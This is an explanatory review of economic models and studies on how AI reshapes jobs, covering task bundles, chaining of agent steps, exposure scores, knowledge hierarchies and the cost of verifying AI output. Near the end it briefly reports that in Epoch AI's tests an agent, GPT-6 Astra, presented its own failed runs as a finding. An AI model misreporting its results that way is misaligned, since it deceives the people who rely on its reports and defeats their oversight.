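Garicano's main evidence comes from travel agents and accountants. Employment of American travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, because customers could easily book flights without them. The agents who remain sell planning and personal service, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025, though some of that rise may have come from lower-paid agents leaving. In accounting, a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 94%, yet the United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and official projections show 5% growth by 2034. The same projections show a 6% fall for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work Garicano considers much easier to separate. These cases fit the theory, but he chose them after the fact, and nobody yet has a reliable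 way to measure the strength of a bundle before AI arrives.

Freelance job posts give early evidence of how clients are changing which tasks they group into a job. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork, examines posts on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing, which a client can easily buy separately or do with ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Posts that involve AI include slightly more tasks than others, and more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before generative AI. Their fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher than those of other posts in the same month and type of work.

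But the pattern held in only 43 of 63 categories of work. In those 43, work that was relatively common in ChatGPT use lost share on Upwork, and work that was relatively uncommon gained share. The other 20 went the opposite way. The comparison cannot establish that AI caused the changes, and clients may ask for AI in projects that were already larger and more unusual.

### Who can do what remains?

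Neither model so far specifies how many people can do the remaining work, which affects pay as much as the value of that work does. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers changed over the same decades. Both did many routine tasks, such as reconciling bank statements or compiling inventories, so their exposure scores would have pointed to similar futures.

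| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers mostly took over | Less expert ones, such as basic bookkeeping | More expert ones, such as computing prices |
| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Typical real hourly wage, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
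| Typical real hourly wage, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker can do every task up to a certain level of expertise and none above it. Workers in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't, so the hardest of those tasks determines who can enter. If a machine takes over the hardest task, people with less expertise can enter the occupation, and employment rises while existing workers' wages fall. If it takes over easier tasks, workers spend more of their time on the work that few others can do. Wages rise, but fewer people qualify. In this model, automation always raises total output but never benefits everyone.

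To test the idea beyond two occupations, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in each task by the wording of its description, on the theory that rare words from a narrow field, such as engineering or masonry, indicate specialised knowledge. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 for 303 American occupations and related the changes in tasks to changes in pay and employment. As the model predicts, pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost relatively inexpert tasks, while the reverse tended to happen in those that lost expert tasks. Occupations that gained tasks overall grew in both pay and employment, and those that lost tasks employed fewer people. Counting tasks therefore explains part of what happened, but it misses the separate effect of expertise, which moves pay and employment in opposite directions.

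Another possible reason for the fall in employment of accounting clerks is that computers made each clerk so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this explanation is plausible, but their model excludes it by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to its price. Their findings on pay are harder to explain this way.

The same distinction applies to new tools. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) contrasts the spreadsheet, which freed accountants from arithmetic, with a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to fetch next, removing the last part of the job that required thought.

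### Workers in the same job can fare differently

Even a correct forecast for an occupation may be wrong for the people in it. For example, two lawyers might have identical exposure scores because both divide their time equally between processing documents and dealing with clients. One is twice as good with documents, the other is twice as good with clients, and they earn the same. If AI takes over the documents and both stay in the job, only skill with clients counts, and the second lawyer becomes worth twice as much as the first.

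In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) tried to measure how common such differences are. They grouped about 19,000 tasks from the O*NET database into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each category. One category takes up more than half of the time in only 2% of occupations, so very few jobs resemble the standard model, in which a worker is assigned to a single task.

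They also needed to know how good individual workers are at each kind of task, which no survey records directly. They inferred it from the careers of Americans in a long-running survey that began in 1979. Suppose software engineers only code, while economists code and write. If someone has worked in both occupations, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code and, once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates how well they write. A person's choice of occupation is further evidence, since people tend to choose work that suits their skills.

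Freund and Mann then simulated what happens when language models automate the information-processing tasks in which they are strongest. In highly exposed jobs, such as office and administrative work, people fall into three groups:

- **Leavers** had chosen the job because they were good at processing information. They move to their next-best occupation and suffer large wage losses.
- **Stayers** are better at customer service or coordination. They gain, since the job now consists mostly of what they do well.
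- **Newcomers** had avoided the job because they were poor at processing information. They move in after AI removes that obstacle, and they gain the most.

In the simulation, average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, mainly because different people now hold the jobs. The average leaves out the losses of workers who left. These results are projections that assume workers must do every task in their job that AI does not do. The 2025 version also holds fixed the prices of what each occupation produces, so it excludes the possibility that cheap AI work lowers those prices. In a later version that models the whole economy, Freund and Mann (2026) find that moderate exposure benefits workers on average.

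### When does the protection run out?

Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation*, a blog post about Gans and Goldfarb's paper, bases its conclusion that labour's share "is unlikely to collapse" on a result about partial automation. The paper's formula gives a much less reassuring answer as machines approach human quality.

In the four-task job, if machines are free and the product's price never changes, the best arrangement with a worker once machine quality passes 0.25 is to automate three tasks. The worker then gives the fourth task full attention, at a quality of 1. The worker adds the difference between the output of this arrangement and the output of four machines.

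| Machine quality | Output with the worker | Output without | Value the worker adds | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $400 | $100 | $300 | 75% |
| 0.50 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 | 50% |
| 0.75 | $10,800 | $8,100 | $2,700 | 25% |
| 0.90 | $18,662 | $16,796 | $1,866 | 10% |
| 1.00 | $25,600 | $25,600 | $0 | 0% |

The pattern is more informative than the dollar amounts, which are unrealistically large because a real price would fall as output grew. The worker's value rises ninefold as machine quality goes from 0.25 to 0.75, then falls to zero, while the largest share of output the worker could claim falls throughout. Rising pay is therefore no evidence that a job is safe. If pay had reached $2,000, the firm would dismiss the worker by the time machine quality reached 0.9, even though the worker still did the last task better than the machine. Gans warns that the effect on wages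 becomes less predictable once the employer can credibly automate the whole job.

Labour's share of one job is not its share of the whole economy, and displaced workers can move to jobs where a person still makes a difference. If no such jobs remain, workers lose this protection everywhere. Autor (2026) shows in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that labour's value grows with output as long as some essential tasks need people. Once none do, a worker's labour is worth only the computing power it saves.

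The inefficiency of splitting a job protects workers less against an agent that takes over every task than against an AI system that takes over only one. An agent that does the whole job doesn't have to hand a difficult customer over to a person, and it can keep the context of the whole case. Learning across tasks may even favour the agent. According to *Workflows and Automation*, large-scale automation brings further gains if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person. Epoch AI's tests suggest that agents still struggle to gather the context that an employee has, so this part of the protection remains for now, but developers are trying to remove that weakness.

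Strong bundles would weaken even without such an agent if context became easier to pass on. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in July, Garicano sees unbundling as a greater threat to workers than automation. If coordination becomes easy, AI takes over more of the tasks and leaves jobs with few tasks left, which many people can do for low pay.

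A strong bundle can also protect one worker while eliminating another's job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models job boundaries as a compromise. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to reconstruct what the expert knew. When operating a machine requires the expert's knowledge of the case, the expert can take over the automated task, and the less expert worker's job disappears. For instance, a senior lawyer who drafts contracts with AI may no longer need the junior colleague who used to draft them.

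Liability is harder to remove by improving AI, because it depends on law and institutions as much as on ability. Garicano points out that a firm can fire a manager and a court can hold one responsible, but that no equivalent arrangements exist for AI. British Progress' *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* goes further, arguing that waged work will disappear only if AI solves the problems that led firms to employ people instead of buying each service from a contractor.

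Radiology gives this view some support. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), observed in June 2025 that the number of radiologists was growing, although he knew of no specific task that they did better than AI. He suggested that the idea of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. That is possible, but a task missing from the list would also explain the growth. If patients, hospitals and courts require a person to take responsibility for a diagnosis, then doing so is one of a radiologist's tasks, and radiologists' jobs depend on how long that requirement lasts.

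## What changes when an agent takes several steps at once?

O-ring and bundle models show how the tasks in a job affect one another, but they mostly leave out the order in which people do them. Order matters once an agent can do several tasks in a row, because nobody has to check the work between tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this saving and shows that a firm can be right to give AI a task that a person would do more cheaply.

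### Steps, tasks and jobs

In Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm must complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce anything. A step is what other economists call a task. Demirer and colleagues use "task" for a stretch of work that one person handles as a unit, and a job is a run of such tasks. The firm therefore decides where one task ends and the next begins, whereas in the standard model the list of tasks is given.

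A firm can complete a step in three ways. In manual work, a person does it without AI. In augmented work, AI does it and a person checks the output. In automated work, AI does it and moves on to the next step without a check.

A data scientist's job might consist of five tasks: defining a business question, finding data, building an analysis, drafting a report and presenting the findings. If the data scientist asks an agent for the report and checks only the result, finding and analysing the data are automated, and drafting the report is augmented. These three steps form a chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. The chain counts as one task, so the job now has three tasks instead of five. In this model, a person must always check a single AI step, so automation happens only inside chains.

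### Why AI may get a step that a person does better

The central formula gives the human time that a chain takes on average:

time for a chain = time to prompt the AI and check its last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the AI's chance of getting one step right. If the final output is wrong, the AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds, so a chain that works half the time needs two checks on average. The formula includes only one step's checking time however long the chain is, so adding a step raises the risk of failure but doesn't add another check to each attempt.

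Suppose step A takes a person 10 minutes and step B takes 20. An AI succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and checking its work takes 10 minutes for A and 12 for B. Using AI for A alone then takes 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 minutes on average, and using it for B alone takes 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A person does both steps | 10 + 20 | 30 |
| AI does both, with a check after each | 12.5 + 15 | 27.5 |
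| A person does A and AI does B | 10 + 15 | 25 |
| AI does both as one chain | 12 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) | 18.75 |

The standard model compares the time the person and the AI would need for each step separately. It assigns A to the person and B to the AI, for a total of 25 minutes. If the AI does both steps in a chain, the total falls to 18.75 minutes, even though the chain fails 36% of the time. Including A adds 3.75 minutes to the AI's part of the job but saves the person 10 minutes.

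If someone had to check A separately, even an AI that never failed could only tie with the person, because the check alone takes 10 minutes. Within a chain, the AI is the better choice once its success rate at A passes 60%. Assigning each step by comparative advantage, to whoever can do it at the lowest relative cost, therefore gives the wrong answer here, and the firm has to compare whole arrangements instead.

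A step can join a chain because of the step before it. In an example from the paper, AI is 95% reliable at a first step that takes a person 25 minutes, but only 30% reliable at a second step that takes a person 6. The third step is easy for AI. The work takes 35.4 minutes if the firm assigns each step separately and 15.6 if AI does all three in one chain. Without the first step, the firm would leave the second to a person, because the last two steps would take 14.8 minutes as a chain but 10.4 if assigned separately. AI gets the second step because it lies between two steps worth automating together. Better AI performance at one step can therefore shift the next step from a worker to AI, even if AI has not improved at that next step.

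### Is checking the last output enough?

The saving depends on two assumptions about verification. One is that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. Demirer and colleagues point out that their argument still holds if each added step requires some extra checking, as long as this takes less time than the step would take by itself. In the example with A and B, the chain remains the fastest option until checking the combined output takes 16 minutes instead of 12.

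The other assumption, that the check catches every failure, is harder to defend. In a small experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people judged whether an AI agent had completed its task. They judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with a chat interface, and in 15 of 23 when the interface also laid out the agent's workflow. In the hardest task, the agent had missed a dependency between two steps, which was difficult to notice from the final output. The problem is the same as with GPT-5.5's bathroom picture.

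Missed errors do more harm in longer chains because each added step can fail. Suppose the reviewer in the example overlooks half of all failures. If a person does A correctly and AI does B, 11% of the accepted work is defective. If AI does both as a chain, 22% is defective. A firm that can't tolerate those defects may have to pay for checks between steps, which removes the advantage of chaining.

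The model also treats each AI attempt as free, as under a flat subscription. Demirer and colleagues argue that the same forces would apply if each attempt carried a charge, but the charge could change which arrangement is cheapest. The three-step chain above needs almost four attempts on average, so repeated failure would be expensive with agents that cost as much to run as those in the Remote Labor Index.

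### Two workflows with the same exposure

Chaining steps together is another reason not to predict what will happen to a job from its exposure score. In a hypothetical workflow, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. Each step it does fairly well takes 8 minutes by hand or 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds 70% of the time. Each step it does badly takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds 30% of the time.

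If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. An easy step would take 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly longer than by hand, and a chain that included a hard step would fail too often. If the two easy steps come first, AI can do both with a single check, in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which cuts the total to 24.2 minutes. Both workflows have the same steps and the same exposure score.

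Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, compares teachers with tutors in Kristin Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*. Both explain material and assess students, but teachers prepare much of their content in advance, so AI could do a stretch of that work in one go. Tutors respond to a student continually, which means any chain of AI steps soon reaches one that needs a person.

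To measure how scattered the suitable steps are, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index. Imagine a planner who can foresee which steps AI will get right on the first attempt. The planner puts each unbroken run of successes into one chain, pays for one check per chain, and completes the remaining steps separately in the cheapest way. The index is the average cost of this plan. If every check takes one unit of time and no step takes less than that by hand, the index is:

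fragmentation index = Σ(1 − qᵢ) × min(tᵢ, 1/qᵢ) + Σqᵢ − Σqᵢ₋₁qᵢ

Here tᵢ is the time it takes to do step i by hand. Only the last term, which adds up the products of neighbouring steps' success rates, depends on the order of the steps. With success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, it equals 1.03. If the same steps alternate, it equals 0.54. Clustering the easy steps therefore lowers the index by 0.49, or about half a check.

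Under the same conditions, the index lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest cost the firm could achieve. This guarantee is loose, since it allows two workflows with the same index to differ in cost by up to a factor of five. The index is useful mainly because a researcher can calculate it without solving the firm's whole planning problem.

### Why better AI may change little and then a lot

Chains also affect how much a firm gains as AI improves. A chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates, so a long chain is useless with mediocre AI but suddenly becomes attractive when AI is very reliable. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that take 6 and 8 minutes by hand. AI quality runs from 0 to 1, and the chance of success equals quality for the easy step and quality to the eleventh power for the hard one.

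| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | A person does both steps | 14.0 |
| 0.60 | AI does the easy step | 12.7 |
| 0.80 | AI does the easy step | 11.0 |
| 0.90 | AI does the easy step | 10.4 |
| 0.95 | AI does both as a chain | 7.4 |
| 1.00 | AI does both as a chain | 4.0 |

Raising quality from 0.8 to 0.9 saves about half a minute, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves more than six minutes. The workflow changes abruptly at a quality of about 0.92, when someone who used to do the hard step by hand starts only checking the result. Total time doesn't jump at that point, but a small further improvement saves almost 30 times as much time as it did before.

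In the model where an agent takes several steps at once, firms automate tasks in groups because neighbouring steps can share one check. Firms also automate in groups in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but there the reason is that a worker who loses one task has more time for the others. Both mechanisms make it risky to extrapolate from early adoption, because a firm may gain little from several generations of better AI and then reorganise after the next one.

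Demirer and colleagues connect this pattern to the "productivity J-curve", the observation that technologies such as electricity brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them. Shahidi goes further in an interview with Kristin Burnham, saying that adoption costs exceed the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. That may be true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the model, which includes no cost of adoption or reorganisation. In the model, better AI can never raise a firm's costs, because the firm can always keep its old arrangement.

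### How the boundaries of jobs move

So far the firm has kept its existing jobs and wages, but in the long run it can also redraw jobs. As in Gans's model of job boundaries, it must then weigh wasting an expert's time on simple work against paying for handovers. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker's wage is proportional to the total skill the job requires, and that the employer pays this wage for every minute. A professor therefore earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board, but handing the board to a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

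The firm minimises the sum, over all jobs, of:

total skill required × (time spent on tasks + time spent handing work over)

The paper's example has three tasks that require skill levels of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing over the work takes 3 hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. The first two rows below come from this example, and the last two extend it to show how AI could change the first task.

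| Situation | Three separate jobs | First two tasks in one job |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over takes no time | 9.0 | 16.0 |
| Handing over takes time | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| AI cuts the skill for the first task from 3 to 1 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| AI also cuts its time from 1 hour to 0.2 | 9.7 | 9.4 |

Because handovers are costly, the firm combines the first two tasks into one job. If AI then lowers the skill that the first task requires, the firm separates them again, because a lower-paid worker now spends those three hours on the handover. If AI also makes the first task much faster, the firm goes back to the combined job. Demirer and colleagues therefore don't predict whether AI will broaden or narrow jobs. That depends on how much AI reduces the skill and time the tasks require, compared with the cost of handing work over, which AI might also reduce by summarising what the last person did.

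These jobs differ from those in the standard model, but they draw on the same list of steps, which stays fixed however capable AI becomes. Like the standard model, this one therefore doesn't cover an agent that finds a completely different way to make the product, as agents sometimes do on freelance projects.

### From one firm to the whole economy

Economists who forecast growth and wages need a formula for the whole economy, usually the CES formula. A sequence of steps that all have to happen seems incompatible with it, because each firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Demirer and colleagues show that many such firms together can still behave according to a CES formula:

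Y = [θ_A·A^ρ + θ_M·M^ρ + (1 − θ_A − θ_M)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the labour of people who manage and check AI, M is manual labour and K is capital. The θ terms are weights, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). ρ is assumed to be negative, so σ is below one.

Firms differ in how well AI works for them, and only those where it works well enough can make a profit. When checking becomes cheaper, more firms can operate, and this changes the economy's mix of inputs even though no single firm replaces manual labour with checking.

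The result gives only limited support for using CES formulas. Demirer and colleagues choose a distribution of firms that produces the formula, which they can do for any σ between zero and one. The result also holds only while every firm organises its work in the same way and both capital and the ratio of manual labour to output stay fixed. The formula's weights depend on the workflow and jobs that firms have chosen, so a forecaster who estimates the weights today and keeps them after firms have reorganised will get wrong answers. Economy-wide data won't reveal the error because they don't show how firms arrange their steps.

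### Do AI steps really cluster?

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions about how people already use AI. They need to know which steps AI could do, which ones it does, and in what order the steps occur. They identify the steps AI could do from the human ratings in Eloundou and co-authors' exposure study, and the steps it does from a 2025 dataset in which Anthropic matched millions of conversations with its Claude chatbot to O*NET tasks.

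O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put the tasks of 872 occupations into a plausible sequence. They also used American Productivity & Quality Center descriptions of 525 business processes, such as purchasing and managing product recalls, in which practitioners had already listed the steps in order. These steps have no AI labels, so the researchers gave each one the labels of the most similar O*NET task, if one was similar enough. Only 15% of steps had such a match.

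| Prediction | Occupations, ordered by GPT-5-mini | Business processes, ordered by practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| AI steps occur in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 by chance |
| AI is more likely to do a step next to another AI step | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely for each neighbour | Too few comparable steps to test |
| AI does less where suitable steps are scattered | No clear effect | A clear negative effect |

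To test the second prediction, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. Without further controls, AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the step immediately before or after. This fell to 4 to 6 points when they compared only tasks within related occupations, or within the same type of activity, which is still considerable given that AI does only 13% of tasks overall. Steps two places away made no clear difference, as expected with such short chains.

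The third prediction matters most for forecasting because it concerns whether exposure across a whole workflow can turn into automation. Demirer and colleagues still reported in a June 2026 summary that scattered exposure lowers AI use in jobs. The estimates in the October version don't support this for occupations, where the effects range from −0.01 to −0.09 standard deviations and none differs reliably from zero. For business processes, the effect is between −0.26 and −0.35 standard deviations. If two groups of processes have the same exposure but one is more fragmented by one standard deviation, the share of steps done by AI in that group is lower by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

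Demirer and colleagues think the effect appears where they can measure the order well. That is plausible, but the result for business processes depends on how similar two descriptions must be before a label carries over from one to the other. The estimate is negative at all eleven similarity cut-offs they tried and ranges from −0.11 to −0.63.

#### How good are the generated task orders?

To check GPT-5-mini, the researchers shuffled the steps of 345 documented business processes and asked it to restore the order. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs the right way round, compared with 50% for guessing, and reproduced the full sequence for 24% of the processes. They repeated the test on records of more than 215,000 real cases, including traffic fines and hospital treatment for sepsis, and it got 68% of neighbouring pairs right. In one travel-expenses process, it placed "Request Payment" first,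 as though an employee were asking for money, but this was the second-to-last step, in which the finance system requests the transfer.

Ten differently worded prompts gave similar results, but this shows only that the model is consistent. Its orderings agree with one another more closely than with the practitioners'. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real effect, but a tendency to put similar topics side by side could create a false one, because the tasks suited to AI are often on similar topics. The business processes largely resolve this problem for the first prediction, because people ordered those steps, but not for the second.

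More basically, the data do not directly show chains of AI steps. Claude conversations come from many people. One accountant may use Claude to gather figures and another to draft a report, and both may check everything. The dataset would then show two neighbouring AI steps, although nobody let AI carry on from one to the other. When the researchers count only tasks that users mostly delegate to Claude, the effects of neighbouring steps become smaller and often statistically insignificant.

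The labels may also be imprecise. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures based on chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. If these activities are often adjacent in a workflow, the classification could produce some of the clustering. The evidence is consistent with chaining, but records of what agents did between human checks would test this much better.

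### An exposure score for agents

In *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) try to address the same problem with a better exposure score. They argue that earlier forecasts assumed an occupation would survive as a "coordination shell" around the tasks that people still do. A paralegal might lose research and drafting to AI but still decide what to look up first and when to consult a partner. An agent given the goal can make many of those decisions itself, so coordination no longer protects the job.

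Their example is an agent that closes a company's monthly accounts at 80% of a bookkeeper's quality. If one person can correct the mistakes of fifty such agents, the employer has little reason to keep bookkeepers for the remaining fifth of the work, so it will eliminate the role and employ a few people to handle exceptions. The chaining model supports part of this argument, since a firm saves time when work doesn't have to return to a person between steps. But in that model, one hard step in the middle can also make the whole chain uneconomic.

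Gupta and Kumar turn their argument into an Agentic Task Exposure (ATE) score for each occupation, region and year:

ATE = sum over tasks of (importance × AI capability × workflow coverage × adoption)

The importance weights add up to one, and the other terms lie between zero and one. The new element, workflow coverage, measures how much of a task an agent can complete without handing it to a person for context, coordination or unusual cases.

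The formula doesn't capture the argument behind it. It adds up separate tasks, so changing their order leaves the score the same. The two four-step workflows above would receive identical scores, although a firm would use AI in only one of them. The formula also has no term for one reviewer supervising fifty agents. Coverage can't exceed one, the value that Gupta and Kumar say earlier measures used implicitly, so an agent's ability to coordinate can prevent a deduction from an occupation's score but can't raise the score above ordinary task exposure.

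The deductions depend on keywords. Words such as "negotiate" reduce a task's coverage by 25%, words about legal responsibility by 30%, words about physical work by 40% and words about emergencies by 20%. This method misses many relevant tasks. It makes a deduction for 13.8% of the 4,577 tasks in the study, but the figure rises to 25% when Gupta and Kumar use a broader set of phrases. Judges tie for the highest score, partly because the keywords for legal responsibility don't match "Sentence defendants in criminal cases". Gupta and Kumar acknowledge the problem and describe their scores as upper bounds.

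The adoption term has an even larger effect on the results. It follows an S-shaped curve with assumed values for each region, and in any year it is the same for every task. For credit analysts, who share the top score with judges, the other three terms together come to about 0.515. Multiplying this by the assumed level of adoption reproduces the study's most striking result, a sharp divide between cities in 2027:

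| | San Francisco Bay Area | Seattle, Austin and Boston | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed adoption in 2027 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Score for credit analysts | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Occupations above the "moderate risk" line of 0.35 | 70.8% | 0% | 0% |

The divide comes from the assumed adoption curves and from where the moderate-risk line is set. If adoption in San Francisco follows the slower curve that Gupta and Kumar test, 2.5% of occupations pass that line in 2027 instead of 70.8%. In Seattle, the top occupation misses it by 0.01. The finding that no occupation reaches "high risk", which starts at 0.65, also follows from the inputs. Even universal adoption would give credit analysts a score of only about 0.515.

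Gupta and Kumar check the scores in two ways. First, they compare their ranking of occupations with an older index of AI exposure that doesn't account for agents. They regard the correlation of 0.84 as validation, but it also suggests that the workflow term changes little. Second, they compare the scores with changes in employment between May 2023 and May 2024. The correlation is −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the period was too early for large effects because San Francisco reached the steepest part of its adoption curve only in spring 2024, but that date is one of the values they assumed.

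## What changes when AI works as a colleague?

Firms divide work into steps and decide who asks whom for help, who supervises whom and who is responsible for mistakes. An AI agent that can do a junior employee's work, or answer a junior employee's questions, changes these relationships. It can therefore raise or lower the pay of people whose own tasks AI does not affect.

### Knowledge hierarchies

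In 2000 Luis Garicano, who later co-wrote the theory of weak and strong bundles, modeled why firms have experts. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the exceptions to an expert, who can solve harder problems but spends time on every question. This hierarchy exists because much knowledge is tacit. Nobody knows how hard a problem is before trying it, and experts can't write down all the answers in advance. Ide and Talamàs (2025) build on Garicano's model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors and wrote in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

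Suppose four workers can each solve half of the problems they meet, and an expert can solve all of them. Answering a question takes the expert half as long as a worker spends on a problem. If all five work alone, they solve three problems in the time each person needs for one. If the four workers pass their exceptions to the expert, they ask two questions in that time, which keeps the expert fully occupied, and the team solves four. In general, the number of workers one expert can support is:

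n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

Here z is the share of problems a worker can solve alone, and h is the time an expert spends on each question. If the workers could solve three-quarters of their problems, the expert could support eight of them. Good workers are therefore worth most to the best experts, and in this model they work in the same firms.

### Adding AI agents to the hierarchy

Ide and Talamàs add a technology that turns computing power into AI agents, all with the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can work on problems themselves or advise others, while non-autonomous agents can only advise. Any firm can rent either kind, and there are more agents than people have time to work with. Some autonomous agents therefore work alone, and the rent for an autonomous agent equals what it produces alone.

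If solving a problem earns $100 and an autonomous agent can solve half of the problems, an agent rents for $50. The expert in the example can replace the four workers with four agents, earn $400, pay $200 in rent and keep $200. A person who knows exactly as much as the agents can then earn only $50.

To see what happens to everyone else, we need a whole economy. Ide and Talamàs draw their charts for one in which people's knowledge is spread evenly, from those who can solve nothing alone to those who can solve everything, and h is one half. Before AI, people who can solve less than 76% of problems are workers and the rest are experts. Solving the model for the two levels of AI knowledge in the charts gives these results:

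| | No AI | AI only advises, knows 85% | Autonomous AI, knows 42.5% | Autonomous AI, knows 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of someone who can solve nothing alone | $36 | $85 | $27 | $43 |
| Pay of someone who can solve 50% | $62 | $85 | $50 | $64 |
| Pay of someone who can solve 80% | $89 | $88 | $130 | $82 |
| Pay of someone who can solve everything | $158 | $124 | $200 | $200 |
| Average pay | $69 | $87 | $76 | $71 |
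| Output per person, with two AI agents for each person | $69 | $87 | $161 | $241 |

#### AI that can only advise

AI agents that can't produce anything themselves are mostly idle, so their rent falls to zero. A worker who uses one can solve 85% of problems and keeps the full value. The least knowledgeable workers gain the most because the AI helps them for free and doesn't compete for their work. People who can solve more than 73% of problems themselves still prefer a human expert, because AI can rarely solve the problems they can't.

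Demand for experts falls, and everyone who can solve between 76% and 98% of problems moves from expert to worker. In this example even the best experts are worse off, though they can gain under other parameter values. If AI could solve less than 36% of problems, nobody would use its advice.

#### Autonomous AI with a worker's knowledge

When AI agents can do routine work, the best experts switch to supervising them. This creates a need for more experts, so people who can solve between 53% and 76% of problems move up from worker to expert. People below that range who can solve at least as many problems as the AI work alone.

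The people who remain workers get worse help. Before AI, the least knowledgeable person had an expert who could solve 76% of problems, but their new expert can solve only 53%. The new expert takes a smaller share of the team's earnings, but this doesn't make up for the worse help, so the worker's pay falls from $36 to $27. The least knowledgeable people gain from AI only once it can solve about 71% of problems. The most knowledgeable gain in every case Ide and Talamàs examine in their main model.

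#### Autonomous AI with an expert's knowledge

Once AI knows as much as an expert, it pushes people who can solve between 76% and 85% of problems back into routine work. People whose knowledge is close to AI's lose income. For example, pay falls from $89 to $82 for someone who can solve 80% of problems. The least knowledgeable gain because they can rent good advice cheaply, and the best experts gain because each can now supervise 13 agents that seldom need help.

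#### Why autonomy raises output but helps the least knowledgeable less

Autonomous agents can solve problems alone when nobody needs them as advisers, so computing power no longer sits idle and output rises. But because an agent can now earn money alone, its time has a price. Someone who needs help with every problem uses half of one agent's time. That costs nothing if the agent would otherwise be idle, and about $43 if it could earn $85 alone.

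In the example, letting AI that knows 85% of the answers work autonomously nearly triples output, but average pay is lower than when AI only advises. The owners of computing power therefore gain more than the total increase in income. Whether people are better off overall depends on who owns the computers, which the model does not specify.

The distinction also limits what we can learn from experiments with AI assistants, several of which found the largest gains among the least skilled workers. Ide and Talamàs point out that those assistants only gave advice. The same workers might be worse off with an agent that does the work itself.

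Two of the model's assumptions matter especially for capable agents. First, it assumes there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents can handle. In an extension that drops this assumption, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed. Second, it assumes knowledge has a single scale, so an agent that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. But agents' uneven results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that an agent may perform like an expert on some parts of a job and like a novice on others.

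### When an agent doesn't ask for help

Workers in a knowledge hierarchy know when they are stuck, but AI agents often fail to detect it. In Epoch AI's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding. If agents don't flag their mistakes, the expert has to check all their work, not just the exceptions. If checking a piece of work takes as long as answering a question, an expert who could have supervised 13 agents can supervise only two, however good the agents are.

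Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. They compare the cost of automating a piece of work with the cost of verifying the result:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial" work, where AI is productive | "Runaway risk" work, where firms are tempted to use AI unchecked |
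| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan" work | "Pure tacit" work |

The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verification, they argue, depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. More work therefore moves into the runaway-risk category, and verification becomes the economy's bottleneck. Even if AI does 99% of the work, the remaining human oversight limits how much of the output people can rely on. This would explain why AI first became popular for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

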